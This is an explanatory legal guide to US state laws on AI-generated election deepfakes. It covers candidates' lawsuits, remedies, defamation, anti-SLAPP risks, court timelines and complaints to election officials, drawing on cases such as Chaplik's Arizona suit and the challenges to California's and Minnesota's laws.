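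| Colorado | Depicted candidate | Distributor | Yes | Compensatory and punitive | Candidate may seek them | The whole violation |
| Delaware | Depicted candidate | Distributor | Yes | Yes | Winning side | None stated |
| Idaho | Depicted candidate | Whoever helped create the content | Yes | General and special | Winning side | Use of synthetic media |
| Indiana | Depicted candidate | Payer, sponsor, or a distributor who removes the label | Yes | Actual | Winning plaintiff | The candidate was depicted in fabricated media |
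| Michigan | Same as Alabama | Anyone who violates the law | Permanent only | No | Winning plaintiff; defendant if the suit is frivolous | The defendant knew the media was false |
| Minnesota | Depicted person, injured candidate, attorney general, county or city attorney | Anyone violating the law or about to | Yes | No | None stated | None stated |
| New York | Depicted candidate | Distributor or publisher | Yes | No | Candidate may seek them | Use of deceptive media |
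| Washington | Depicted candidate | Sponsor, for damages | Yes | General and special | Winning side | Use of synthetic media |

Six of the ten laws protect only a candidate who appears in the fake. Suppose an AI video shows a sheriff denouncing a state senate candidate. In Michigan, both could sue. In Washington, the senate candidate couldn't, because the video didn't alter his appearance or speech. The sheriff could sue there only if she were also a candidate.

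Only the people and officials in the table can seek an injunction under Minnesota's law, so an ordinary voter who believed the fake can't. The Montana Legislature's *Statutes Governing the Use of AI in Elections and Campaigns* (2024) describes the law more loosely, as letting "a person" seek one.

Whom a candidate may sue varies just as much. In Colorado, a candidate can sue anyone who distributed the fake in violation of the law, which can include a supporter who knowingly shared it. According to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute, *Ind. Code § 3-9-8-6*, Indiana limits suits to those who paid for or sponsored the ad and anyone who received it with a disclaimer and knowingly, intentionally or recklessly removed or altered that disclaimer before passing it on. In Idaho, a station or website normally isn't liable, but it can be if it removes the label or edits a genuine ad into a fake one.

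All of these laws are hard to use against an anonymous account, because the candidate usually has to sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order the platform to identify the account's owner.

### Injunctions without damages

New York's law is typical of those that let candidates seek an injunction but not damages. Under the New York State Senate's *Political communication*, a candidate depicted in a fake can ask for a court order against distributing, publishing or broadcasting it, along with court costs and attorneys' fees.

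New York's law is inconsistent about what the defendant must have known. The labelling duty now requires actual knowledge, but the clause on lawsuits still covers a distributor who "knew or should have known". A court would have to decide whether a candidate can sue a consultant who carelessly forwarded a fake. The consultant would argue that he had no duty to label it and so broke no law. The candidate would answer that the campaign behind the fake broke the law, and that the clause allows suits against anyone who carelessly distributed it.

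Minnesota lets a candidate sue anyone "reasonably believed to be about to violate" its deepfake ban, so a leaked script or a boast on social media might be enough to start a case before an ad appears. But the candidate can't recover damages, and the law doesn't provide for legal fees. If the opponent takes the ad down for good, there is nothing left for a court to stop, and the candidate still has to pay a lawyer.

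The main weakness of an injunction-only law is that a campaign can run an unlawful fake, wait for someone to sue, delete it and owe little or nothing. The advantage is that a campaign or citizen who misjudges the law doesn't risk a ruinous payment over one video. The remedy also targets the ad itself, which may be enough for a candidate who mainly wants the fake removed.

Michigan allows only a permanent injunction, which a court grants when it decides the case. The Michigan Legislature provides that a plaintiff "shall not seek preliminary injunctive relief", so an order will probably come too late for the current election. It could still stop the opponent from reusing the fake in a later race.

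Alabama's law also mentions only permanent injunctions but doesn't expressly forbid temporary ones. A candidate could argue that judges keep their ordinary power to grant temporary orders. The defendant would reply that the legislature wrote "permanent" to rule them out.

Arizona's remedy is weaker still. A candidate who wins under the Arizona Legislature's *Digital impersonation of candidate or other person* gets a declaration, a formal ruling that a recording or image is a digital impersonation. The ruling doesn't order anyone to delete anything, but the candidate can show it to reporters, broadcasters and platforms in the hope that they act on it.

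An Arizona court can also grant an injunction and damages, but only if the fake is sexual and the plaintiff was not a public figure, so nearly every candidate is ruled out. The law's definition of an impersonation excludes "commentary, parody, satire, criticism or artistic expression", and an opponent could argue that any attack ad is criticism. The candidate would have to reply that inventing someone's words goes beyond criticising them, because otherwise the law would protect almost no one in a campaign.

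In Arizona, a candidate needs clear and convincing evidence for a preliminary declaration but only has to show that the claim is more likely true than not for a permanent one. The judge's early findings carry no weight later in the case.

### Injunctions with damages and fees

*Deepfakes in Elections*, a presentation to Vermont legislators (Underhill and Kuckuk, 2025), treats injunctions and suits for damages as separate remedies. Washington offers both. Under the Washington State Legislature's *Action by candidate for relief and damages*, a candidate can seek an injunction to block publication and can sue the ad's sponsor for general or special damages. *Special damages* cover specific financial losses, such as the cost of ads correcting the fake, while *general damages* cover harm that has no exact dollar amount, mainly harm to reputation.

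In Washington, a candidate who sues must prove the use of synthetic media by clear and convincing evidence. Having labelled the media is an *affirmative defence*, so the sponsor has to raise it and normally has to prove it. Idaho's law works the same way but covers only audio and video.

Colorado's remedies are more generous because a candidate can win punitive damages, which punish the defendant on top of compensating the plaintiff. But its standard of proof is also stricter. The candidate must prove the whole violation by clear and convincing evidence, including that the distributor knew or recklessly ignored that the candidate never said or did what the fake shows.

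The Indiana General Assembly's *HEA 1133* (2024) says that a winning candidate "is entitled to recover" actual damages, an injunction, court costs and reasonable attorney's fees. In most other states, the judge can choose whether to award fees. Under the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 15 of the Delaware Code*, the candidate sues in the Court of Chancery, where a judge decides without a jury. The Delaware law also covers distributors who didn't know that the item was a deepfake but reasonably should have.

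Suppose a candidate spends $60,000 on ads to correct an unlabelled fake, then sues over it. She and her opponent each spend $50,000 on lawyers. The table assumes the court accepts the cost of the ads as a loss caused by the fake, and it leaves out any award for harm to her reputation.

| State | What she could recover if she wins | What she could owe her opponent if she loses |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | $110,000 plus punitive damages | No fees under the deepfake law |
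| Indiana | $110,000 | No fees under the deepfake law |
| Delaware, Idaho, Washington | $110,000 | $50,000 |
| New York | $50,000 | No fees under the deepfake law |
| Alabama, Michigan | $50,000 | $50,000 if the suit was frivolous |
| Arizona, Minnesota | Neither sum | No fees under the deepfake law |

In a disclosure state, even a strong injunction may not stop a deepfake for good. A campaign that loses in Washington can probably add the required label and run the same video again. The Kentucky General Assembly's *Action against use of synthetic media in electioneering communication* lets a candidate ask for an order requiring the sponsor to include a clear and conspicuous disclosure. Under such an order the fake keeps running with a notice attached, but the judge has less reason to worry about silencing a campaign, which may make the order easier to get.

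### Lawsuits by voters and organisations

Most states don't let voters sue over a deepfake that misled them. California's AB 2839 was the main exception. Before a federal court blocked it, people who received a banned deepfake could sue, as could candidates, political committees and election officials. In June 2026, Wiley Rein still described California as a state where "anyone (not just the candidate)" can sue, but nobody can use that right while the court's order stands.

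The argument for such a broad right is that a candidate may not want to sue. A lawsuit draws attention to the fake, costs money and takes time away from the campaign. A fake may also hurt people other than the candidate it shows, as with a video of a governor announcing the wrong election date. But if every viewer can sue, the maker of one satirical video could face lawsuits from strangers across the state, and political opponents would have a reason to organise them.

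Michigan and Alabama take a middle course, letting an organisation sue if it represents the interests of voters whom the fake is likely to deceive. Neither statute lists the groups that qualify. A civic group that runs voter education would have a good claim to qualify, while a political party would have to argue that its own supporters are among those voters. A super PAC formed to elect one candidate would probably find it harder to qualify, though neither statute expressly excludes it.

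Michigan and Alabama both try to discourage abusive lawsuits. In Michigan, the judge must review every complaint when it arrives. If it looks frivolous, the judge suspends the defendant's duty to respond and orders the plaintiff to explain why the case should continue. A plaintiff who can't do so loses the case and may have to pay the defendant's lawyers, and the judge can also penalise the plaintiff's attorney. Alabama has nearly the same procedure.

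### Rights over a person's face and voice

A candidate may also be able to sue under a law that protects everyone's likeness, whether or not an election is near. For example, a 2026 Hawaii law reported by Axios requires the subject's consent for a deepfake in an ad.

Consent is the main issue under a likeness law. The plaintiff typically has to show that the defendant used the plaintiff's face or voice without permission, for a purpose the law covers. The plaintiff generally doesn't have to show that anyone believed the ad, so an AI disclaimer may not protect the campaign that ran it. Likeness laws also usually aren't limited to a set period before an election.

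A claim under a likeness law could fit the ad in which an AI double of James Talarico recites his real posts. That the words are genuine matters much less under such a law, because the complaint is that somebody used a copy of his face and voice without permission.

Likeness laws may not cover campaign ads. Many apply to advertising or trade, which courts usually understand as selling something. If every political ad needed the consent of the people in it, a campaign couldn't show an ordinary photograph of its opponent without permission, so judges have a strong reason not to apply older likeness laws to political ads. Hawaii's law is narrower because it concerns deepfakes, so a court could apply it to campaign ads without restricting real photographs.

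Wiley Rein compares likeness claims to suits for trademark or copyright infringement and names Montana and Virginia as states where a depicted candidate could bring one. A Montana candidate may therefore have a likeness claim in addition to the one under the election law. WashU Law also lists a Utah law on unauthorised AI impersonation, which took effect in May 2025 and is separate from the state's disclosure law.

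The comparison with property is less helpful for calculating damages. A court can estimate what an actor would have charged to appear in a commercial, but there is no usual fee for a senator to appear in an opponent's ad attacking him. A candidate who brings a likeness claim is likely to benefit more from an injunction than from damages.

### How a deepfake claim differs from defamation

*Defamation* is a false statement of fact that harms someone's reputation. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the US Supreme Court held that a public official who sues for defamation over criticism of official conduct must prove *actual malice*, meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true. Actual malice doesn't require hatred or spite. Courts apply the same rule to candidates and require clear and convincing proof of actual malice.

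Most deepfake claims don't require harm to reputation. In the fake video of Jon Ossoff, the remark about farms and Instagram makes him look out of touch, but a court might not find it damaging enough for defamation. Under Washington's law, a candidate in his position would have to show that the video was a realistic fake that gave a fundamentally different impression from reality, and that it appeared in a campaign ad covered by the law.

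The two claims also differ on whether truth is a defense. If an AI clone of a candidate confesses to a bribe he really took, the accusation's truth could defeat a defamation claim, but the deepfake claim could still succeed because he never made the confession. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), the Supreme Court held that even a deliberately altered quotation doesn't establish actual malice unless the change materially alters the meaning. That rule would hinder a defamation suit over Talarico's real posts, but a suit over the invented remarks praising them would have a better chance.

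Actual malice is often easier to prove with deepfakes than with ordinary political attacks. A campaign that orders a clone of its opponent's voice knows that the opponent didn't speak the words. But a supporter who reposts the clip may believe it's real, and a candidate would struggle to prove otherwise.

The Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 1442* (2023) would also have let a candidate sue only if someone had altered the candidate's appearance, action or speech "with actual malice". The law that Washington enacted that year has no such requirement. Without it, a candidate can win more easily, but a defendant has a stronger argument that the law punishes honest mistakes.

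A candidate might plead both claims because each covers gaps in the other:

- A deepfake claim may bring a court order early in the case. Judges are traditionally reluctant to block allegedly defamatory speech before trial.
- Defamation may bring damages in states such as New York and Minnesota, whose deepfake laws don't provide them.
- Defamation has no pre-election window, and a label doesn't automatically defeat it. If the label makes clear that the scene is invented, though, the defendant can argue that nobody would take it as fact.

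In Indiana, according to the Digital Media Law Project's *Indiana Defamation Law*, a statement that accuses someone of a crime or of professional or sexual misconduct is *defamation per se*, so the plaintiff needn't prove actual damages. A deepfake of a candidate confessing to bribery would qualify, but one of a candidate promising to raise taxes wouldn't, even if it lost the candidate more votes.

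The deepfake laws of Arizona, Colorado, Idaho, Kentucky and Washington expressly leave other legal claims available. Oregon's exclusive remedy applies to violations of its disclosure law, so a candidate there should still be able to sue for defamation. But if a defamation suit puts the truth of an accusation in dispute, the opponent's lawyers can demand documents and question the candidate under oath about it. A candidate with an embarrassing record may prefer to argue only about whether the video is fake.

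### Costs and risks for the plaintiff

In the United States, each side normally pays its own lawyers, whoever wins, but some deepfake laws allow the winner to recover legal fees from the loser. A law that allows this for winning plaintiffs, like Indiana's, helps a local candidate who couldn't otherwise afford to sue. A law that allows it for whichever side wins, like Washington's, can deter the same candidate, who may have to pay a well-funded opponent's large legal bill after losing. The judge can decline to award those fees, but the candidate won't know whether that will happen when deciding whether to file.

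A candidate who asks for a temporary restraining order or a preliminary injunction may also need to post a *bond*. This is money, or an insurer's promise to pay, that compensates the defendant if the court later decides it shouldn't have granted the order. None of the ten laws in the first table sets or waives a bond, so each court's general rules apply, and judges often have wide discretion over the amount. If the order would stop an ad with $300,000 of booked airtime, the opponent will probably ask for a bond of about that size. The candidate would argue for a smaller one, since the opponent can fill the airtime with a different ad.

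The larger risk may come from *anti-SLAPP laws*, which most states have. A SLAPP, or "strategic lawsuit against public participation", is a suit meant to silence a critic. These laws let a defendant ask a judge to end a suit over public speech soon after it begins.

The details vary, but the procedure usually has two steps. The defendant first shows that the suit concerns speech on a public issue, which is easy when the speech is a campaign ad. The plaintiff must then show that the claim is legally sound and supported by enough evidence. The court usually pauses the exchange of evidence in the meantime. If the plaintiff fails, the judge dismisses the claim and in many states must order the plaintiff to pay the defendant's legal fees. A losing candidate may therefore owe fees even where the deepfake law itself wouldn't require it.

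A candidate with a simple deepfake claim may get through this procedure. In Washington, he could submit the video, a sworn statement that he never said the words and an expert's analysis of the file. A claim that depends on what the defendant knew is more likely to be dismissed, because the proof may be in the opponent's emails, which the candidate can't yet demand. In a suit that combines deepfake and defamation claims, a judge could therefore dismiss the defamation claim for lack of evidence of actual malice and order the candidate to pay the fees for that part, while the deepfake claim goes ahead.

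Anti-SLAPP laws generally don't apply when the state sues to enforce a statute, so a candidate who files a complaint with an election agency avoids most of these costs.

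## Getting a court order before voting ends

A candidate who has the right to sue over an election deepfake needs a court order before voting ends. The candidate's lawyers control how quickly the case is filed, and after that the pace depends mostly on the judge. A search of news and court reports from 2019 to December 2026 found no order requiring a campaign to remove or label an election deepfake. State trial court records are hard to search, so a judge may have issued one that nobody reported.

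### Saving the ad and finding its sponsor

A sponsor can delete or edit an online ad at any time, so the candidate's lawyers need to save it first. They would download the video and record it playing on a phone and on a computer, with the account name, date and view count visible. Both recordings matter in states that require a disclosure label, because a label that viewers can read on one device may be hidden on the other. Whoever makes the copies then signs a sworn statement explaining how they were made.

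The candidate also has to prove that the video is fake. In a report on Arizona's deepfake bill, the Arizona public radio station KAWC (2024) described proof as a separate question that could depend on the situation. Its example was a video that seems to show a candidate having sex on a beach in Thailand. Travel records might settle that case. It is harder to prove that a ten-second recording of a supposed private phone call is fake, because the candidate may have only a sworn denial and expert audio analysis.

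Expert evidence can also be unreliable. When Minnesota defended its deepfake ban in 2024, its expert, Professor Hancock, filed a declaration citing nonexistent sources. He admitted that he hadn't reviewed it closely enough to catch them, according to *Kohls v. Ellison*, a page by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, whose lawyers challenged the ban. A candidate's expert may have only a day to write a similar declaration.

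Finding the sponsor of a paid ad is often quick. The ad usually names whoever paid for it, Google and Meta publish libraries of political ads, and broadcasters keep public files on the political airtime they sell. In a Republican congressional primary in Arizona in July 2026, public records showed that Google had displayed an attack ad on Joseph Chaplik more than 420,000 times and that the super PAC behind it had paid a media firm $60,000 for digital advertising against him, according to Phoenix New Times' *Joseph Chaplik sues for defamation over dark-money PAC’s attack ads*.

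Those records didn't show whether a rival campaign was involved. Chaplik's lawyer said he had no direct evidence of that without *discovery*, the stage of a lawsuit when each side can demand documents and testimony from the other. Discovery normally takes months, so a candidate who needs a quick court order can sue the group named on the ad but probably not the people he suspects of directing it.

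The process takes longer when the account is anonymous. After the judge allows a subpoena, the platform may have only an email address and an IP address, and the candidate then has to subpoena the internet provider too. Many courts also give the account's owner notice and a chance to object. In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), the Delaware Supreme Court refused to let a town councilman obtain the name of an anonymous online critic because he hadn't produced enough evidence to support his defamation claim. Identifying the account's owner will probably take weeks, even for a candidate with strong evidence.

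### The Cooke and Bichler letters

A demand letter costs much less than a lawsuit and can set a deadline of a few hours. It also helps to prove knowledge, because a sponsor who keeps running a video after receiving a sworn denial will struggle to claim that it thought the words were real. But the letter gives the opponent something to publicise, and waiting for a reply delays going to court.

Rebecca Cooke's letter to Derrick Van Orden in Wisconsin had all of these problems. Her lawyers sent it on September 30, 2026, and objected to a "pattern of posting misleading AI-generated videos", Chris Walker (2026) reported in *Dem Candidate Sends “Cease and Desist” Order to Republican Over Deepfake Ads*. The headline is misleading in calling the letter an order, because only a court can issue one. The lawyers singled out an August post in which an AI version of Cooke says she wants to "take advantage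 of as much corruption as possible" and give free healthcare to "every illegal alien". Cooke said such fakes "undermine our democratic process", according to Walker.

Van Orden mocked the demand with his AI video of a duck in a Democratic Socialists of America T-shirt, so the letter led to more AI content. Cooke also had little legal leverage. Wisconsin requires labels on AI campaign videos but isn't among the states known to let candidates sue over a missing label, so she would probably have had to sue for defamation or under another general law. The August video had also been online for at least 30 days when she wrote, and a judge could have asked why she needed an emergency order at that point.

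In North Carolina, the Democratic state senate candidate Jessica Bichler sent a cease-and-desist letter in August to the Republican incumbent, Michael Lee, over his AI ads. North Carolina has no law on AI in campaign ads, so Lee had no duty to label them. Bichler would have had to show that the ads broke some other law, for example by making a damaging claim about her that Lee knew was false.

### Filing the suit and asking for an early date

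A candidate can file the complaint and the request for an emergency order together, and lawyers who have prepared can do this very quickly. Christopher Kohls, who makes political parody videos, sued California over AB 2839 and requested a preliminary injunction on September 17, 2024, the day the governor signed it, according to the court's order in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024). He had been able to read the bill in advance, whereas a candidate who has just discovered a fake has to prepare the filing from scratch.

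Most suits under state deepfake laws belong in state court, but a sponsor from another state can often move the case to federal court if more than $75,000 is at stake. The new judge then has to read the papers from the beginning, which can delay a ruling by several days.

Arizona law sets an unusually strict deadline for judges, who "shall rule on the motion for preliminary declaratory relief within two days" of receiving the papers, not counting weekends and court holidays. A candidate can file this motion if the election is within 180 days. On this motion, the judge can issue only a preliminary declaration that the ad is fake, not an order to remove it.

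New York's law gives these suits priority on the court's calendar but sets no deadline for a ruling. California's AB 2839 also gave requests for an order precedence over other civil cases, until a federal judge blocked the law. Priority gets the candidate an earlier hearing, but a judge can still take a week to decide.

Elsewhere, the candidate can ask the court to rule by a particular date. In July 2026, the political committee that challenged Montana's deepfake law asked for a ruling by September 25. The judge ruled on September 16, according to the page *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen* on AI Challenge Watch, a site that tracks lawsuits over AI laws.

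### Temporary restraining orders and service

To get a temporary restraining order in federal court without notice to the other side, a candidate must submit sworn facts showing that serious harm will happen before the other side can be heard. The candidate's lawyer must also explain what they did to notify the other side or why notice shouldn't be required. Many state courts have similar rules.

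Seeking an order without notifying the other side is especially risky when the order would stop speech. In *Carroll v. Princess Anne* (1968), local officials in Maryland obtained a ten-day order against a white supremacist group's rally without trying to tell the group. The US Supreme Court overturned the order for that reason. A candidate's lawyer should therefore call and email the opposing campaign before going to the judge. Campaigns usually have a lawyer on hand, and both sides may be able to argue by video the same afternoon.

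A federal restraining order granted without notice is limited to 14 days, but one that begins on October 20 or later can last until the polls close on November 3. It may therefore decide the dispute in practice, even though it is meant to be provisional. The sponsor can ask the judge to lift the order on two days' notice, and a judge who knows that no later hearing will matter is likely to examine the first request more closely.

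*Service* is the formal delivery of court papers to the defendant. A process server can reach a local campaign office in an hour. The super PAC in Chaplik's case was based in Virginia, so serving it required someone there or a lawyer willing to accept the papers. An out-of-state group can also argue that the court has no power over it, but that argument is weak if the group aimed its ads at the state's voters.

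If a defendant can't be found, the candidate may be unable to serve them before the election. Arizona partly solves this by letting the judge issue a preliminary declaration against an absent defendant if the complaint is sworn and a separate declaration explains why reasonable efforts at service failed. If the candidate hasn't served the defendant within 90 days and nobody has appeared to contest the case, the claim against that defendant normally ends and the preliminary declaration expires.

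### Prior restraint and the preliminary injunction

The hardest part of a candidate's lawsuit is persuading a judge to stop a political ad before trial. An order that stops speech before a final ruling on whether the speech is lawful is a *prior restraint*, which American courts presume to be unconstitutional. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court overturned an order against a newspaper and treated punishment after publication as the proper remedy for abuses of press freedom.

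Judges are reluctant to grant these orders partly because they have so little time. Two days after a video appears, nobody has questioned its maker under oath or tested the experts' evidence. If the judge wrongly stops the ad, the sponsor loses days of campaigning it can't get back. In *Organization for a Better Austin v. Keefe* (1971), the Supreme Court lifted an order against leaflets criticising a Chicago-area real estate agent after it had been in force for more than three years. A two-week order can do comparable damage at the end of a campaign.

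The candidate may lose votes to a fabrication and the sponsor may lose the chance to speak before the election, so both can claim harm that money won't repair. Gregg Leslie, who directs the First Amendment Clinic at Arizona State University, told Phoenix New Times that injunctions against future speech "should be very rare". He said Chaplik was asking a judge to "order this group to stop speaking during election season".

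In a clear case, a candidate has a good answer to free speech objections, because the order would stop one fabricated recording and leave the sponsor free to make the same accusation in its own words. The candidate can also ask for a label instead of removal, as in Kentucky, though forcing a campaign to carry a notice also raises free speech problems.

Delay weakens any request for an emergency court order. In the Minnesota case, the judge held that state representative Mary Franson had waited too long to challenge the deepfake ban, because she had known about it since voting for it in 2023. A candidate who uses a debate to complain about a video but waits two weeks to sue could face the same objection.

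The candidate may also be unable to prove what the sponsor knew this early in the case, and an anti-SLAPP motion can delay that proof further. In Colorado, the sponsor has 63 days after being served to file one, according to *The Evolution of Colorado’s Anti-SLAPP Statute*. If the sponsor is served on October 21, the deadline is December 23.

Judges sometimes stop ads quickly. In October 2026, only days after the plaintiffs sued, a judge blocked the Trump administration from buying ads they called political propaganda (Naham, 2026, *Judge wastes no time putting emergency stop to Trump's 'propaganda' ad buys*). On October 30, four days before the midterms, a federal judge ordered the government to pull three taxpayer-funded commercials (Phillips, 2026, *3 taxpayer-funded Trump administration ads must be taken down, judge rules*). One of them praised the president's claim that every American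 would receive $5,000 if Republicans kept control of Congress.

These orders show that a court can act in the last weeks of an election. They are weaker evidence that a court would act against a campaign, because a candidate or super PAC can claim free speech rights that the government doesn't have. In the first case, the Justice Department used a common defence, arguing that there would soon be nothing left to block. A campaign whose ad is about to finish its run could make the same argument.

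### Whom an order can reach

In federal court, an injunction binds the defendants, their employees and agents, and anyone who knows of the order and actively works with them. An order against a campaign also covers the advertising agency that places its videos. It doesn't cover a stranger who saved the video and posts it independently, so the deepfake may keep spreading after the candidate gets the order.

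The order must describe what it forbids precisely enough for the sponsor to obey it. If it names only one video file, the sponsor may post a slightly shorter version. An order against "misleading content" is too vague and restricts lawful criticism. A better order would forbid the sponsor from distributing any AI version of the candidate speaking the words in an attached transcript.

A sponsor that ignores an order can be held in contempt of court and fined until it complies. The candidate first has to return to court and prove the violation, which may take several more days. A well-funded group might decide that a fine after the election is worth paying. The people who run it have more reason to obey, since a judge can also jail people for contempt.

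Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act usually prevents a candidate from suing YouTube or X over a campaign's deepfake, and Arizona's law contains a similar protection for platforms. A federal judge ruled against a California law requiring large platforms to remove such deepfakes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025).

Even a candidate who wins a judgment against the person who posted the material may not be able to force the platform to remove it. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), a lawyer won a judgment over defamatory reviews on Yelp, and a trial court ordered Yelp to remove them. California's supreme court held that Section 230 protected Yelp from that order, even though the lawyer hadn't sued Yelp. A platform may still choose to remove a video after seeing a judgment against its maker.

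Section 230 protects a "provider or user" of an online service, so it may also protect a supporter who only reposts someone else's fake, but it doesn't protect the person who made it. It has an exception for intellectual property, and federal appeals courts disagree about whether that exception includes state rights in a person's likeness. A candidate may therefore be able to sue a platform over the use of their likeness in some parts of the country but not in others.

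Section 315 of the Communications Act gives broadcast stations "no power of censorship" over ads in which a candidate's own campaign uses the candidate's voice or picture. If a television ad opens with a fake confession by an opponent and ends with the sponsoring candidate appearing on screen to approve the message, the station can't cut the confession. In *WDAY* (1959), the Supreme Court held that stations aren't liable for defamation in such ads. The candidate depicted in the fake therefore has to seek an order against the campaign that bought the airtime.

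Section 315 doesn't force stations to carry super PAC ads. A station can reject one, and it may be liable if it knowingly airs defamation. If a super PAC's television ad contains a deepfake, sending the stations a letter with a sworn denial could work faster than a lawsuit, but it won't affect copies of the ad online.

### Appeals

The losing side can usually appeal a preliminary injunction immediately. In federal court, a party generally can't appeal a temporary restraining order, though appeals courts make exceptions for orders that work like injunctions. A full appeal takes months, so the sponsor would ask for a *stay*, which suspends the order during the appeal.

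If a court blocks an ad, the sponsor has a strong argument for a quick appeal. In *National Socialist Party v. Skokie* (1977), the Supreme Court held that a state that restrains speech must provide immediate appellate review or suspend the order. A candidate could win an order on Friday, have an appeals court stay it on Monday, and see the ad return for the last week of the campaign. A candidate who is denied an order can also appeal, but the ad keeps running in the meantime.

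### A fake posted on October 20, 2026

Suppose that on Tuesday, October 20, 14 days before the election, a super PAC posts an AI video of a state senate candidate confessing to bribery, without labelling it as AI. The candidate's lawyers save the video, identify the group from the sponsor notice on the ad and send a demand letter that afternoon. The group refuses, and the lawyers file a suit and a motion on Wednesday.

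| Step | Fast schedule | Slow schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Video appears | October 20 | October 20 |
| Suit and motion filed | October 21 | October 21 |
| Hearing | By October 23 | November 25 |
| Ruling | By October 23 | December 21 |

The fast schedule uses Arizona's limit of two court days and assumes the judge receives the papers on the day of filing. The slow schedule uses the Montana case, in which the court held a hearing 35 days after the motion and ruled 26 days after that. The Montana plaintiffs wanted to run AI ads rather than stop one, and they asked for a decision by late September. A candidate with two weeks left would therefore probably get an earlier hearing.

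The California case was faster than Montana's but still too slow for this candidate. The judge granted Kohls's injunction on October 2, 2024, according to the Associated Press' *California's new law against election deepfakes blocked by judge* (2024). That was 15 days after Kohls filed, and at the same pace this candidate would get a ruling on November 5, two days after the election.

The Minnesota challenge was much slower. Franson and Kohls sued on September 27, 2024, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Minnesota representative sues attorney general, says deepfake ban violates First Amendment*. The court held a hearing on December 17 and denied an injunction on January 10, 2025. At that pace, a case filed on October 21, 2026 would get an injunction ruling on February 3, 2027.

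Even the fast ruling comes after some people have voted, and how many depends on the state:

- **New York:** In-person early voting opened on October 24, so a ruling on October 23 would come just in time for those voters, but not for everyone voting by post.
- **Washington:** Counties had to mail ballots by October 16, four days before the video appeared.
- **Arizona:** Early voting began on October 7. A ruling on October 23 would come 16 days later, and it would leave the video online.
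- **Minnesota:** Absentee voting began on September 18, more than a month before the video.

A restraining order granted on October 23 could still protect anyone who hadn't voted, and in federal court it could last until November 6. It couldn't change ballots already cast, so saving two days at the start can matter more than winning a longer injunction later.

If the group waited until Friday, October 30 to post the video, even Arizona's deadline would be of little use. A judge who received the papers that afternoon would have until Tuesday, election day, to rule. If the papers arrived on Monday, the deadline would be the day after the election.

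Only a temporary order could help at that point. In states such as Michigan, where candidates can seek only a permanent injunction, the wait is likely to be much longer. Kohls's case against AB 2839 took more than 11 months to reach a permanent ruling. Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025) dates that ruling to August 29, 2025.

### Joseph Chaplik's suit and other candidate lawsuits

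Joe Chaplik, a former Arizona state representative, sued the super PAC Conservatives for Effective Government and its treasurer under the state's deepfake laws on July 9, 2026, 12 days before the Republican primary for a US House seat. The super PAC's billboards and street signs showed an AI-made image of Chaplik outside a vacant office block, wearing a T-shirt with a black fist and the words "Worker Power". They called him "Job Killer Joe Chaplik" and did not disclose the use of AI.

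He wanted a preliminary injunction and damages. Phoenix New Times reported that with less than a week left before the primary, the court had not held or scheduled a hearing. Neither the newspaper nor Leslie could find an earlier case that cited either of the Arizona laws in the suit.

If Chaplik had requested a preliminary declaration when he filed on Thursday, July 9, and the judge had received the request that day, the two-day deadline would have required a ruling by Monday, July 13. The lack of a hearing suggests he asked only for an injunction, which that law doesn't give candidates, though the court may instead have missed its deadline. A declaration would have left the signs standing, but Chaplik could have shown it to voters and reporters for eight days before the primary.

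Chaplik might not have won a court order. The image had to convince reasonable viewers that it accurately depicted something he had said or done. His lawyers argued that people would think the picture "actually represented" him. The super PAC could reply that the shirt and fist were an obvious way to criticise his record, and Arizona's definition excludes criticism. The second law he cited applies only when someone knowingly misrepresents a candidate with a fake and intends to damage the candidate's reputation, according to FindLaw's *Arizona Revised Statutes Title 16. Elections and Electors § 16-1024*. That would require evidence of what the group's staff knew and intended.

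Chaplik also sued late. The group's video ads began in early June, and he complained about the signs at a debate late that month, but he didn't sue until July 9. Leslie suggested that such suits may aim to publicise a candidate's answer to an attack rather than to win in court, but Chaplik's campaign hadn't publicised this one.

In Montana, three candidates who objected to AI mailers complained to the state instead of suing. Drew's *Digitally altered political mailers spur lawsuit over Montana AI law* describes mailers that showed two Republican lawmakers waving a pride flag and wearing a pronoun button. The state's campaign regulator began investigating the complaints. The committee behind the mailers then sued the state in federal court and won the September order that protects it from enforcement.

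Chaplik's suit also included a defamation claim over a video ad about a bill against AI-generated child sexual abuse images. The ad mentioned his vote against an early version but not his vote for the final one. Defamation claims like this rarely produce a quick result. In New Jersey, a judge held the Camden County Republican Party liable in November 2026 for a 2023 mailer that called state senator Paul Moriarty a drunk driver. The court still hadn't decided the damages (Martinez, 2026, *Camden County GOP Liable for Moriarty Mailer*).

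Two Wyoming legislators, J.T. Larson and Cody Wylie, sued a political committee in 2024 over messages telling voters that the two had voted to remove Donald Trump from the presidential ballot. The legislature had never held such a vote, but a judge dismissed the case for lack of evidence of actual malice, WyoFile reported.

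## Complaining to election officials and prosecutors

A candidate who can't sue over an election deepfake, or can't afford to, can report it to an election agency or a prosecutor. In some states, such as Colorado, any voter can too. A complaint costs nothing, but officials decide whether to pursue it and how fast. Officials in Colorado and Montana decided four complaints about AI campaign material in 2026. They treated the material as satire in every case, and the results became known 108 to 114 days after the complaints.

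### Where complaints go

Where to complain depends on the penalty. The agency that oversees campaigns usually handles civil fines, such as the secretary of state in Colorado and Oregon, the ethics commission in Wisconsin, or the Commissioner of Political Practices in Montana. Florida's 2024 act sends complaints about missing AI disclaimers to the Florida Elections Commission and calls for an expedited hearing. Complaints about crimes go to the police or a prosecutor. In Texas, for example, Vikki Goodwin took her complaint about Dan Patrick's ads to a sheriff's office.

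In Louisiana, local district attorneys, supervised by the state attorney general, generally decide whether to prosecute someone who leaves the AI disclaimer off a campaign ad, according to the Kansas Press Association article. The state's board of ethics enforces the separate disclosure rule for campaign calls that use an AI copy of a public figure's voice. If a group used one cloned voice in both an online ad and an automated call, the candidate might have to complain to both the district attorney and the board.

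The official who receives a complaint may also be a politician with a stake in the result. Colorado therefore sends complaints against the secretary of state, or a candidate for that office, to the attorney general.

An agency can collect evidence that a candidate would otherwise get only through discovery. In Colorado, the Elections Division of the secretary of state's office can request relevant documents while it investigates. But the state's open records law doesn't cover those documents, so the candidate can't request them for use in a separate lawsuit.

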